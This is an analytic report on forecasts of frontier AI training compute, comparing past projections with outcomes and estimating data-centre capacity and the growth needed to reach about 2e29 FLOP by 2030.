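The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes four scenarios. In one, compute and data face no substantial limits before 2030. In another, shortages of hardware, energy and data slow progress. The OECD cites the same work on supply limits for both scenarios, which shows that the evidence leaves room for either outcome.

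Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper also relied on Epoch AI's analysis and made no new estimate of the largest run. These documents show that experts and a leading developer found the analysis credible, but they don't make its figure of 2e29 FLOP any more certain, because none of them re-estimated the supplies behind it.

### How many estimates are independent

Several of the other projections also share inputs with Epoch AI.

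| Projection | What it shares with Epoch AI | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | Three of the four authors, and data | Measurements of about 500 supercomputers |
| RAND | Growth rate of chip production | Estimates of power demand and grid delays |
| Dean | Chip efficiency trend and estimates of who owned chips in 2024 | Forecasts of company shares and how companies use chips |
| Aschenbrenner | Data on chip prices | Arguments about investment and natural gas |
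| International AI Safety Reports | Chart of the four limits and power ranges | Review by outside experts |
| Google DeepMind | Analysis of the four limits | A judgement about power |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | None stated | Contracts and spending plans |

A mistake in a shared input would affect several of these projections at once. For instance, if chip efficiency improved more slowly than Epoch AI estimated, both its figure and Dean's would be too high. Agreement among the projections is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent ones. Later accounts also tend to omit the uncertainty. Epoch AI's 80% interval for the power limit spans a factor of 100, but readers usually see the result as a single number or as a statement that growth can continue.

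The company plans are the most useful addition because the contracts and construction sites are evidence largely independent of Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI did use an early report of OpenAI's 5 GW plan to set the top of its range for a single campus, but the newer plans go well beyond that report, and SemiAnalysis tracks construction site by site. The plans and the tracking together make it less likely that a shortage of power or chips would rule out a run of 2e29 FLOP. They offer much less support for a forecast that someone will carry out such a run, since OpenAI and Anthropic are buying most of this capacity to serve customers as well as to train models.

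## How forecasts made before 2024 turned out

Forecasters have projected training compute since at least 2018, and many of the dates they forecast for have passed. Most early forecasts tried to estimate how long a very fast growth trend could last.

### OpenAI's tenfold trend

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. Compute increased 300,000-fold from AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that made deep learning popular, to AlphaGo Zero in 2017. OpenAI counted operations where it could and otherwise estimated compute from the hardware, usually assuming 33% utilisation. It aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true value, which is accurate enough for a trend this steep.

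OpenAI gave no end date for the growth of the largest training runs. It thought the trend could last several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough, since the largest runs still used hardware worth only a few million dollars. It also warned that no one can tell from past trends how long growth will continue.

The trend OpenAI described in “AI and Compute” broke at about the time it was published. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* estimates that the largest training runs grew by less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten. AlphaGo Zero had used 1,860 petaflop/s-days, and GPT-3 used 3,640 in 2020. A petaflop/s-day, the standard unit at the time, is a day's work at 1e15 operations per second, or 8.6e19 FLOP.

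One reason is that AlphaGo Zero was a poor end point, because simulated games took up most of its compute. Another is that researchers had started with very few chips. According to OpenAI, most results before 2014 used one to eight GPUs, and large-scale results before 2016 used 10 to 100. The field could move from a handful of chips to hundreds cheaply, but it could not repeat that increase.

The training compute of OpenAI's GPT series grew almost that fast. Parekh cites a New York Times calculation that training GPT-1 took 18 quintillion operations in 2018 and that training GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took nearly an octillion (1e27). This 50 million-fold increase puts Astra at about 9e26 FLOP and average growth at eight- to ninefold a year. But GPT-1 was tiny for its time, with about one nine-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's compute, so most of this growth was catching up with the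 largest training runs.

### How long anyone could afford it

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated when the trend would become too expensive:

years left = log₁₀(maximum cost ÷ current cost) × years for the cost to grow tenfold

Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, including earlier experiments, at about $10 million. Compute per dollar had been improving tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so if the growth trend in training compute continued, the cost of the largest project would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey set the maximum cost of a project at $20 billion for a company, about the research budget of Amazon or Google, and $200 billion for the US government, or 1% of GDP, the share that the Manhattan Project had taken. The cost would then exceed the company limit between early 2022 and early 2023, and the government limit by mid-2024. If new hardware made compute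 1,000 times cheaper, the trend could last until about 2028.

Carey presented these dates as upper bounds, and they were correct, but the trend ended for reasons other than money. GPT-3 probably cost about $4.6 million to train, thousands of times less than Carey's limit for a company.

The estimate of falling prices also held up. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero's final run at about $3 million. Grok 4's final run cost around $500 million in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). A dollar bought about 19 times as much training compute as it had eight years earlier, a rate of tenfold improvement every six years.

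Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, was bolder. Carey quotes his 2018 statement to a congressional committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five more years on proven hardware. Applied to AlphaGo Zero's 1.6e23 FLOP, that gives:

1.6e23 × 10⁵ ≈ 1.6e28 FLOP

GPT-4, the largest known training run in mid-2023, used an estimated 2e25 FLOP, so the forecast was about 800 times too high. Carey had called the forecast bold at the time, because no company could have afforded a run that large.

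### Cost, chips and congestion

In *AI and Compute*, a paper for Georgetown University's research centre CSET, Lohn and Musser (2022) extended OpenAI's trend line to find out when it would become implausible. They used Google's cloud prices and assumed that chips always ran at full speed, which gave a deliberately low estimate of the costs.

| Comparison | Cost | Date when one run on the trend would cost as much |
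|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US economy | Total GDP | June 2026 |

Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and suspected that it already had. GPT-3 was trained with far less compute than the 20,000 petaflop/s-days that the trend predicted for its release date.

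Lohn and Musser were right that training compute would fall below their trend line. Extended further, the line passes 2e29 FLOP in early 2025. Grok 4, released that July, used about a thousandth of the compute on the line, and GPT-6 Astra used about one nine-thousandth. Lohn and Musser also predicted that growth would slow rather than stop, and training compute has since grown about four- to fivefold a year.

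They were less accurate about what would follow, expecting AI progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on "brute-force" scaling. Algorithms did improve a great deal, but GPT-6 Astra still used roughly 3,000 times as much compute as GPT-3.

One of their estimates turned out surprisingly close, mostly by luck. They defined GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, as a model with 100 times GPT-3's parameters, or 17.5 trillion. They estimated that training it would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or 3.9e25 FLOP, about twice the current estimate for the real GPT-4. But their formula, which came from OpenAI's 2020 research, implied only about 370 billion training tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, published shortly afterwards, a model with that many parameters would need 3.7e28 FLOP, almost a thousand times as much.

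Their calculation for chips also contained large errors, which largely offset each other. They assumed that data centres received 35 million AI chips a year, and found that by December 2025 a training run that followed the trend would need three years' worth of those chips, all running for three years. The annual figure was far too high, as they suspected, since Nvidia sold only 2.7 million H100s and H200s in 2024. But their assumption that each chip achieved 163 trillion FLOP/s was too low, since Meta's H100s achieved about 400 trillion. Cumulative sales by the end of 2025 provided roughly half the computing power they had assumed.

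The third limit was congestion in the traffic between chips. Lohn and Musser called managing this traffic arguably the main obstacle to larger models, citing Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model trained on 4,480 GPUs. Some experts doubted that developers could split such models much further. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI has since used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Texas site for GPT-6 Astra, its largest run so far.

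### A slower trend and a better forecast

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report (2020) forecast when developers would have enough compute to train transformative AI, using six estimates of the amount needed. Cotra projected the supply from separate forecasts of the price of compute, developers' spending and algorithmic progress.

In 2022 Tamay Besiroglu and co-authors at Epoch AI projected training compute from a single trend. They used data on more than 100 notable models, which showed compute doubling every six months in the deep learning era, or quadrupling every year. They assumed that growth would eventually slow to the older pace of Moore's law, doubling about every 20 months.

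To estimate when growth would slow, they repeated Carey's calculation with their slower growth rate. They found that fast growth could last about 8 more years if chips improved slowly, 12 with moderate progress and 18 with rapid progress. They weighted these cases at 75%, 20% and 5% and simulated 10,000 paths, with growth falling gradually from the fast rate to the slow one.

| Year | Median for the largest run | Range |
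|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8e25 FLOP | 2e25 to 1.4e26 FLOP |
| 2030 | 5e28 FLOP | 5e26 to 3e29 FLOP |

This forecast is the most accurate of the early ones. At the start of 2025, the largest known runs had used about 5e25 FLOP, well within the forecast's range. Grok 3, released that February, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates at above 1e26 FLOP, and it exceeded the top of the range. By July, the forecast's median had reached about 1.5e26 FLOP, a third of Grok 4's compute. The median for September 2026 is about 7e26 FLOP, close to GPT-6 Astra's 9e26.

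These results so far test only the growth rate, because the assumed slowdown had hardly begun by 2026. Later data also support that rate. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024 grew 4.4× a year, though with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 11.8×.

Besiroglu and co-authors set the lower end of their range for 2030 too low, at 5e26 FLOP. Grok 4 reached that level about five years early. Their median for 2030 is a quarter of Epoch AI's later figure of 2e29 FLOP. They described their numbers as projections of past trends, not as an overall best guess.

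### When high-quality text would run out

The best-known forecast about data came from Villalobos and colleagues in 2022. They expected developers to use up the stock of high-quality text, probably before 2026, and the stock of lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

A 2024 update to the 2022 forecast moved the main date back, projecting that the largest training sets would match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Two findings by other researchers explain most of the change. The 2022 estimate had treated books, scientific papers and similar curated sources as about half of all high-quality text, which kept the total to roughly 10 trillion tokens. Experiments then showed that carefully filtered web pages could be at least as useful, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Other experiments showed that models can learn from the same text several times, which raised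 it by another factor of two to five.

The first forecast failed within two years. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, more than the entire high-quality stock in the original estimate, and developers kept increasing the compute of their largest runs after that. Datasets grew roughly as expected, but the forecast was wrong about which text was useful.

It is too early to judge the revision, because the period it covers has only just begun. It will also be hard to judge later, because developers are using more synthetic data and could use up the stock of human-written text without any visible break in training compute.

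### Reports that larger runs had stopped paying off

A different objection became popular in late 2024, when press reports claimed that larger pre-training runs no longer improved models enough to justify the cost. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how the following months seemed to confirm this. Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing when OpenAI released it in February 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI considered it worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5 followed in August and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before.

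Epoch AI gives a different explanation for GPT-5. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then improved post-training enough that a model could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. As a rough illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training would match a model that had cost about $200 million. With competitors ahead in programming, OpenAI had good reason to choose this cheaper and faster approach.

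Chips were also in short supply. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a training run of 1e27 FLOP would need at least 200,000. Such a run would probably have occupied about half the company's chips for three months, when OpenAI also needed them for customers and experiments.

Both explanations implied that the pause would end. Post-training compute was growing roughly tenfold every four months and would soon match pre-training compute, and new data centres were about to open. In September 2025 Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. A year later OpenAI confirmed this by describing GPT-6 Astra as its largest run.

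One forecast was that no new pre-training run of 1e27 FLOP would appear until 2027. This may have been slightly too cautious. Astra came close to 1e27 FLOP, although its total probably includes reinforcement learning, and Nesov's 2026 model puts the pre-training of that year's largest models at 1.3e27 FLOP.

It is harder to tell whether the extra pre-training helped. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and the model's test results don't separate their effects. Astra scored 65% on a test of scientific computing tasks, up from 22% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, it scored 98%, up from 83%. But on a broad index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61.2, only 0.3 points above Sol and below the 65.7 scored by Anthropic's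 Claude Fable 5.1.

xAI's Grok 4 gives the sceptics some support. It used more compute than any other known model of its time, but was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI, while the compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold a year. The 2024 reports were therefore fairly accurate about what developers would do for the next year and a half, but wrong if read as a forecast that developers would stop scaling up.

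### Forecasts and outcomes

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Tenfold annual growth could last several more years | Less than one doubling from 2018 to 2021 | Growth rate too high |
| Brockman, 2018 | Five more years of the trend, or 1.6e28 FLOP | 2e25 FLOP in 2023 | Growth rate too high |
| Carey, 2018 | Cost ends the trend by 2022–2028 | The trend ended around 2018 | Right as an upper bound |
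| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | The trend breaks by early 2025, and growth continues more slowly | Growth of about 4–5× a year | Right |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Congestion holds back larger models | Runs on over 100,000 chips | Limit avoided |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 8e25 FLOP in 2025 | 5e25 FLOP in January, 5e26 in July | Close, then too low |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022 | High-quality text runs out before 2026 | Larger training sets and runs | Limit avoided |
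| Press reports, late 2024 | Larger pre-training runs no longer pay off | A pause, then OpenAI's largest run in 2026 | Temporary causes mistaken for a lasting limit |

The largest errors came from the assumed growth rate, because growth compounds. Over five years, tenfold annual growth gives a result about 100 times as large as fourfold annual growth would.

Forecasters also underestimated how much companies would spend, although this isn't yet visible in the cost of a single run. Epoch AI estimated the cost of 45 frontier models and found that it grew 2.4× a year, while OpenAI's trend would have required five- to eightfold annual growth. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to show that the cost of the most expensive run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4. That cost is still far below Carey's $20 billion.

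But Carey's limit, which was based on Google's research budget, was meant to cover experiments too. OpenAI, a much smaller company, was projected to spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025, almost half of that limit. In the same year, Microsoft planned to invest $80 billion in AI data centres, and Alphabet raised its total capital spending plans to $85 billion. Both figures far exceed the cost of the $2 billion training run that Lohn and Musser had described as within the means of a nation-state.

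Researchers used better techniques to get around some limits, namely congestion, high-quality text and, to some extent, precision. Lohn and Musser thought developers would soon run out of ways to speed up chips by using fewer bits per number. GPT-3 had used 16 bits, but some developers have since trained models partly at 8 bits.

A chip shortage is the clearest example of a limit that held back training runs. It helped delay OpenAI's next very large run by more than a year, but the delay ended once new data centres opened. The slowdown around 2018 may be a similar case, if Epoch AI is right that larger runs had to wait for dedicated clusters.

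### What this record can teach about 2030

These forecasts are too few for a reliable success rate. Several used the same OpenAI chart, so they are not independent, and only the 2022 Epoch AI projection gave a number and range that can be scored directly.

Three to five years after publication, the forecast's median ranged from 1.6 times too high to about 3 times too low. Since 2030 is now about as far away as 2025 was at publication, a threefold error in either direction would be unsurprising even if the trend continues. For a projection of around 2e29 FLOP, that gives a range of 7e28 to 6e29 FLOP.

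The current trend has a firmer basis than OpenAI's had in 2018 because it covers more than twice as many years and includes large commercial runs. But further growth would start from runs that already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas the 2018 trend started from experiments that cost almost nothing. A run of 2e29 FLOP would use about 220 times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra.

Slower growth has also made it harder to predict when training runs will reach a limit. When compute grew tenfold a year, an estimate of chip supply that was ten times too low moved the predicted date of a shortage by only one year. At fourfold annual growth, the same error moves it by 20 months. Epoch AI's 80% interval for the 2030 power limit spans a factor of 100, or more than three years of growth at that rate.

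The early forecasts also left out some limits. Carey considered only money, and Lohn and Musser's three limits did not include electricity, which Epoch AI now expects to be the first limit reached. None of the forecasts made before 2024 anticipated that OpenAI would train a flagship model with less compute than the one before it because post-training offered a better return. A similar discovery before 2030 could leave the largest run well below what power and chips would allow.

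## Data centres and training runs since 2024 against the projections

By November 2026, the largest AI data centre had enough chips to complete a training run of about 2e28 FLOP in six months. The largest run with a public estimate, GPT-6 Astra's, used about 9e26 FLOP, roughly a twentieth as much.

### The largest sites

Epoch AI estimates the computing capacity of large AI data centres and when each phase opens. In its data, the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and several companies have held the record in turn.

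| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 80,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.5 million |
| January 2028 (planned) | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million |

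The November 2026 figure comes from Epoch AI's dashboard. The site-by-site data give Colossus 2 only 1.1 million H100-equivalents from July 2026, so either the site has grown since then or Epoch AI has raised its estimate.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2 had 946 MW of IT power, which excludes cooling. Divided among its 1.5 million H100-equivalents, that is about 630 W each. The 2024 power calculation allowed 1,370 W for an H100 and its share of the other equipment, so power per unit of computing has fallen by a factor of about 2.2. The 2024 analysis assumed it would fall by a factor of 1.28 a year, or about 1.8 by now. The comparison is rough because the power and capacity estimates are two months apart.

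The listed sites added up to about 9 million H100-equivalents at the end of June 2026 (leaving out a test entry that duplicates Google's Omaha site). Manufacturers had sold roughly 31 million by then, so more than two thirds of that capacity was elsewhere or not yet installed. The list has only one site in China. A site larger than any listed could be missing, although a gigawatt campus is hard to hide from satellites.

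The planned sites would not keep up the pace of doubling every seven months. If that trend continued, the largest site would have over 5 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, well above the 3.7 million planned for Hyperion. Growth from Colossus 2 to Hyperion would be about 2.2× a year, compared with 3.3× so far. Developers may still announce larger sites or speed up existing ones, but a new gigawatt site takes about two years to build, which leaves little time to surpass Hyperion by early 2028.

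### What the sites could train

The hardware formula converts these capacities into training runs. For six months at 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 and Hyperion would deliver:

1,500,000 × 2e15 × 0.4 × 15,800,000 ≈ 1.9e28 FLOP

3,700,000 × 2e15 × 0.4 × 15,800,000 ≈ 4.7e28 FLOP

Colossus 2 would deliver about a tenth of the projected 2e29 FLOP, and Hyperion about a quarter. If the developer trained at 16 bits and reached only 21% utilisation, Colossus 2 would deliver 5e27 FLOP and Hyperion 1.2e28.

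Even the lower figure for Colossus 2 is well above the trend line. Starting from Llama 3.1 405B and growing 4.1× a year, the line reaches about 1.1e27 FLOP in December 2026. At 8 bits and 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could complete that run in 11 days.

No developer has all of Colossus 2 for one run, however. Epoch AI lists the site's users as SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the programming company Cursor. According to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Elon Musk said in April 2026 that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once. The site had about 560,000 H100-equivalents that month. An equal split would have given each model 80,000, enough for 1e27 FLOP in six months, which is close to the trend line. The split was surely unequal, since Musk described one of the models as having 6 trillion parameters and another 10 trillion.

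A six-month run of 2e29 FLOP needs 16 million H100-equivalents. If the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, one campus will have that many in late 2028. At the slower pace of the planned sites, one campus would reach that number around the end of 2029, still in time for a run in 2030.

### The largest known runs

The next table compares the largest known runs with the 2024 trend line. The last column divides the compute that the largest site at the time could have delivered in six months by the compute the run used.

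| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Trend line (FLOP) | Six months at the largest site ÷ run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | 3.8e25 | 27 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5e26 | 9e25 | 7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5e26 | 1.5e26 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9e26 | 8e26 | 15–21 |

The gap between data centre capacity and the size of training runs has therefore been large before. It narrowed in 2025, when xAI used an unusually large part of its capacity for Grok, and then widened again. Grok 3 and Grok 4 were three to four times above the trend line, while Astra is almost exactly on it. Since Grok 3, the largest known run has grown only about 1.8× a year.

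The comparison with the trend depends heavily on Astra's figure, because Grok 4 was still the largest run in Epoch AI's data in mid-2026. If that figure is wrong and nothing has passed Grok 4, the largest run is less than half the size the trend implies for December 2026.

The figure of 9e26 FLOP for Astra is a newspaper's calculation, but it is consistent with OpenAI's use of more than 100,000 chips in Texas. If these were Nvidia GB200s, they were equivalent to about 250,000 H100s and would have needed 52 days at 8-bit precision or 104 days at 16-bit. Both are plausible lengths for a frontier run. The true figure could be a few times higher, since the Texas site had about 510,000 H100-equivalents by May 2026.

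Public estimates of training compute are getting harder to make. Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP has 33 entries, none released after mid-2025. Eight have no compute figure, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The largest entry is Grok 3, at 4.6e26 FLOP, compared with 3.5e26 in Epoch AI's other data. With the higher figure, growth from Grok 3 to Astra falls to about 1.5× a year.

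When a developer discloses too little about a model, Epoch AI often infers its training compute from test scores. It fits a curve to models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the new model's scores. Epoch AI tested the method by estimating each known model's compute from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The method overestimates compute when a developer has found a more efficient way to train, because the better scores look like the result of a larger run.

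GPT-4.5 illustrates the uncertainty. The list's estimate, based on the model's test scores, is 6.4e25 FLOP. But in its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI expects GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than Grok 4, whose final run cost about $500 million. A similar cost would suggest several times 1e26 FLOP.

SpaceXAI's next model, Grok 5, may be larger than Astra, but its parameter counts give only a very uncertain estimate of its training compute. Musk hasn't confirmed whether the 6-trillion or the 10-trillion-parameter model will become Grok 5. If every parameter were active and the developer followed the Chinchilla rule, training the two models would take 4e27 and 1.2e28 FLOP, respectively. With one in eight parameters active and 120 training tokens per active parameter, it would take only 4e26 and 1.1e27 FLOP. Developers prefer sparse models, which makes the lower figures more likely.

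### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave outsiders a rare figure to check their estimates against. He said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and some considerably less (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The models below 1e26 FLOP included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. At the assumed speed, Colossus 2 could do 1e26 FLOP in under a day.

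机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) specifies that the figure is for a single training run. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports that a follow-up message confirmed the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. The figure therefore covers more of the training than Epoch AI's 2024 projection does, which makes its low value more striking.

McCandlish did not name the models, and "most" allows for a few larger ones. The statement also doesn't cover models from before 2026 or models that Anthropic hasn't released. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov guessed that some versions of Claude Opus, probably 4.5 to 4.8, used less than 1e26 FLOP, but that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, used more. Nesov gave 3e26 FLOP as an illustrative figure for the first version of Fable, and even that would be about a third of Astra's estimate.

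Nesov had estimated 3e26 FLOP for the initial training of the Opus 4 series. The new information suggested a figure about a quarter as large, so Nesov revised several assumptions, including numerical precision, model size and the number of tokens per parameter. Epoch AI's speculative figure of 1.5e26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, may also be too high, although McCandlish's statement covers only later models.

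Anthropic has a reason to publicise low compute figures. In 2026 it began recommending that regulation of large developers' models start at 1e25 FLOP instead of 1e26, and McCandlish used the disclosure to argue that the higher threshold misses capable models. The disclosure also supports Anthropic's view that it trains more efficiently than its competitors. But the lower threshold would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation, and McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing the figure put the company at a competitive disadvantage. The disclosure is still better evidence than an outside estimate based on test scores.

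It is less clear what counts as one run. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic both probably continue pre-training existing models instead of always starting from scratch. A developer could then count either the latest stage or all training since the model's first batch. Epoch AI raises a similar problem with synthetic data, since a small model may be trained on text generated by a much larger one. Leaving out the larger model's training understates the compute used in the whole process.

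### Why runs are smaller than they could be

Some of the gap may exist because developers usually keep training compute confidential and often don't release their strongest models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a chart of pre-training loss for Anthropic's models. According to 机器之心, the chart shows three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the last has a much lower loss than earlier ones. OpenAI's equivalent chart also includes an unreleased model from November. Any of these models could have come from the largest training run of 2026.

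But secrecy can't explain much of the gap at the largest site. A hidden run that used all of Colossus 2 from July to December would have reached at least 1.4e28 FLOP, but several companies share the site. Anthropic's disclosure also suggests that hidden runs can be smaller than outsiders assume.

Spending on other work explains more of why final training runs are small. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. Downing (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's compute bill was $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, with most of it going to research and development and less than a third to serving Claude's customers. At Grok 4's cost per operation, a run of 1e26 FLOP would cost about $100 million, so the research budget could have paid for more than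 40 of them. For Anthropic, at least, serving customers is not the main reason that final runs are small.

Anthropic's compute budget has also grown much faster than most of its training runs. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so its annualised spending rose about 90-fold. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, used 3.6e25 FLOP, so a 2026 model just under 1e26 FLOP used less than three times as much.

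Developers spend their compute this way partly because they expect better returns. In the best-documented case, GPT-5, OpenAI relied on better post-training of a smaller model. According to Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP of pre-training to follow the pattern of earlier generations.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, or post-trained the smaller model for longer, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the experimental compute and the high-quality training tasks. Reinforcement learning requires many experiments, and each one takes more compute on a large model because the model has to generate all the attempts at the tasks. Although GPT-5's final training run was smaller, Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

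This way of saving compute was partly temporary. Tripling post-training compute adds only 2% to the total when pre-training uses 100 times as much, but it doubles the total once the two are equal.

Better algorithms could have a more lasting effect. McCandlish attributes many recent gains to algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even without much larger runs. OpenAI's loss figures are consistent with this. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined 13 OpenAI models tested on the same private code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The chart shows release dates and losses but no compute, so it can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger runs.

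More efficient algorithms don't necessarily make the largest runs smaller. They lower the cost of matching an existing model, but a developer that wants the best possible model can use them in a larger run. The developer has to decide whether extra compute would help more in a final run or in the experiments that produce the next algorithm. In 2026 Anthropic used it mostly for experiments, while OpenAI ran experiments and also paid for its largest training run yet.

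Software work also causes some delays, because chips at a new site don't help much with a large run until the software can use them. SpaceXAI planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026 but had not done so by early December. Its engineers spent six to eight months rewriting the software for training, reinforcement learning and inference, according to 新智元.

Developers have also begun to discuss holding runs back for safety. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits, based partly on pre-training loss, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but pointed out that loss has drawbacks as a limit, and it leaves out everything a model learns through reinforcement learning. Nesov cites a post in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists a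 pre-training run delayed until January 2027 among the company's voluntary measures, and guesses that this run will use about 1.5e27 FLOP.

A short delay hardly affects a projection for 2030. A lasting limit on how far loss can fall could matter much more, and Epoch AI's 2024 model of power, chips, data and latency doesn't include one. Such a limit wouldn't cap compute directly, but better algorithms would let developers reach it with smaller runs, so the largest run could stay far below what the data centre sites allow.

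### The growth still needed

The growth needed to reach 2e29 FLOP depends on which run is the starting point.

| Starting point | Growth per year to mid-2030 | Growth per year to the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 9e26 FLOP in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) | 4.1× | 3.5× |
| 5e26 FLOP at the end of 2026 (no run larger than Grok 4) | 5.5× | 4.5× |
| 1e26 FLOP at the end of 2026 (upper limit for most 2026 Claude models) | 8.8× | 6.7× |

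Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year over the long run, so the growth required in the first two rows is roughly a return to that pace. Either rate would still be more than twice as fast as the largest known run has grown since Grok 3. The last row is relevant only if the whole industry has moved to small runs, and Astra is evidence against that.

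Developers could get much of the growth in training compute by using a larger share of a site's capacity. Astra's compute was about 5% of what Colossus 2 could deliver in six months. If the largest site grows 2.2× a year, as the plans for Hyperion imply, it will have about 26 million H100-equivalents in mid-2030, and a six-month run of 2e29 FLOP would use about 60% of its capacity. If the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would have about 115 million H100-equivalents, and the same run would use 14%.

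The faster path seems implausible for a single campus. Even if chips become 1.4× as efficient each year, 115 million H100-equivalents would draw about 20 GW in mid-2030, twice the capacity of the campus that OpenAI leased in August 2026. The slower path needs only about 5 GW. One site would be enough for that run, but its owner would have to use more than half of it to train a single model for six months.
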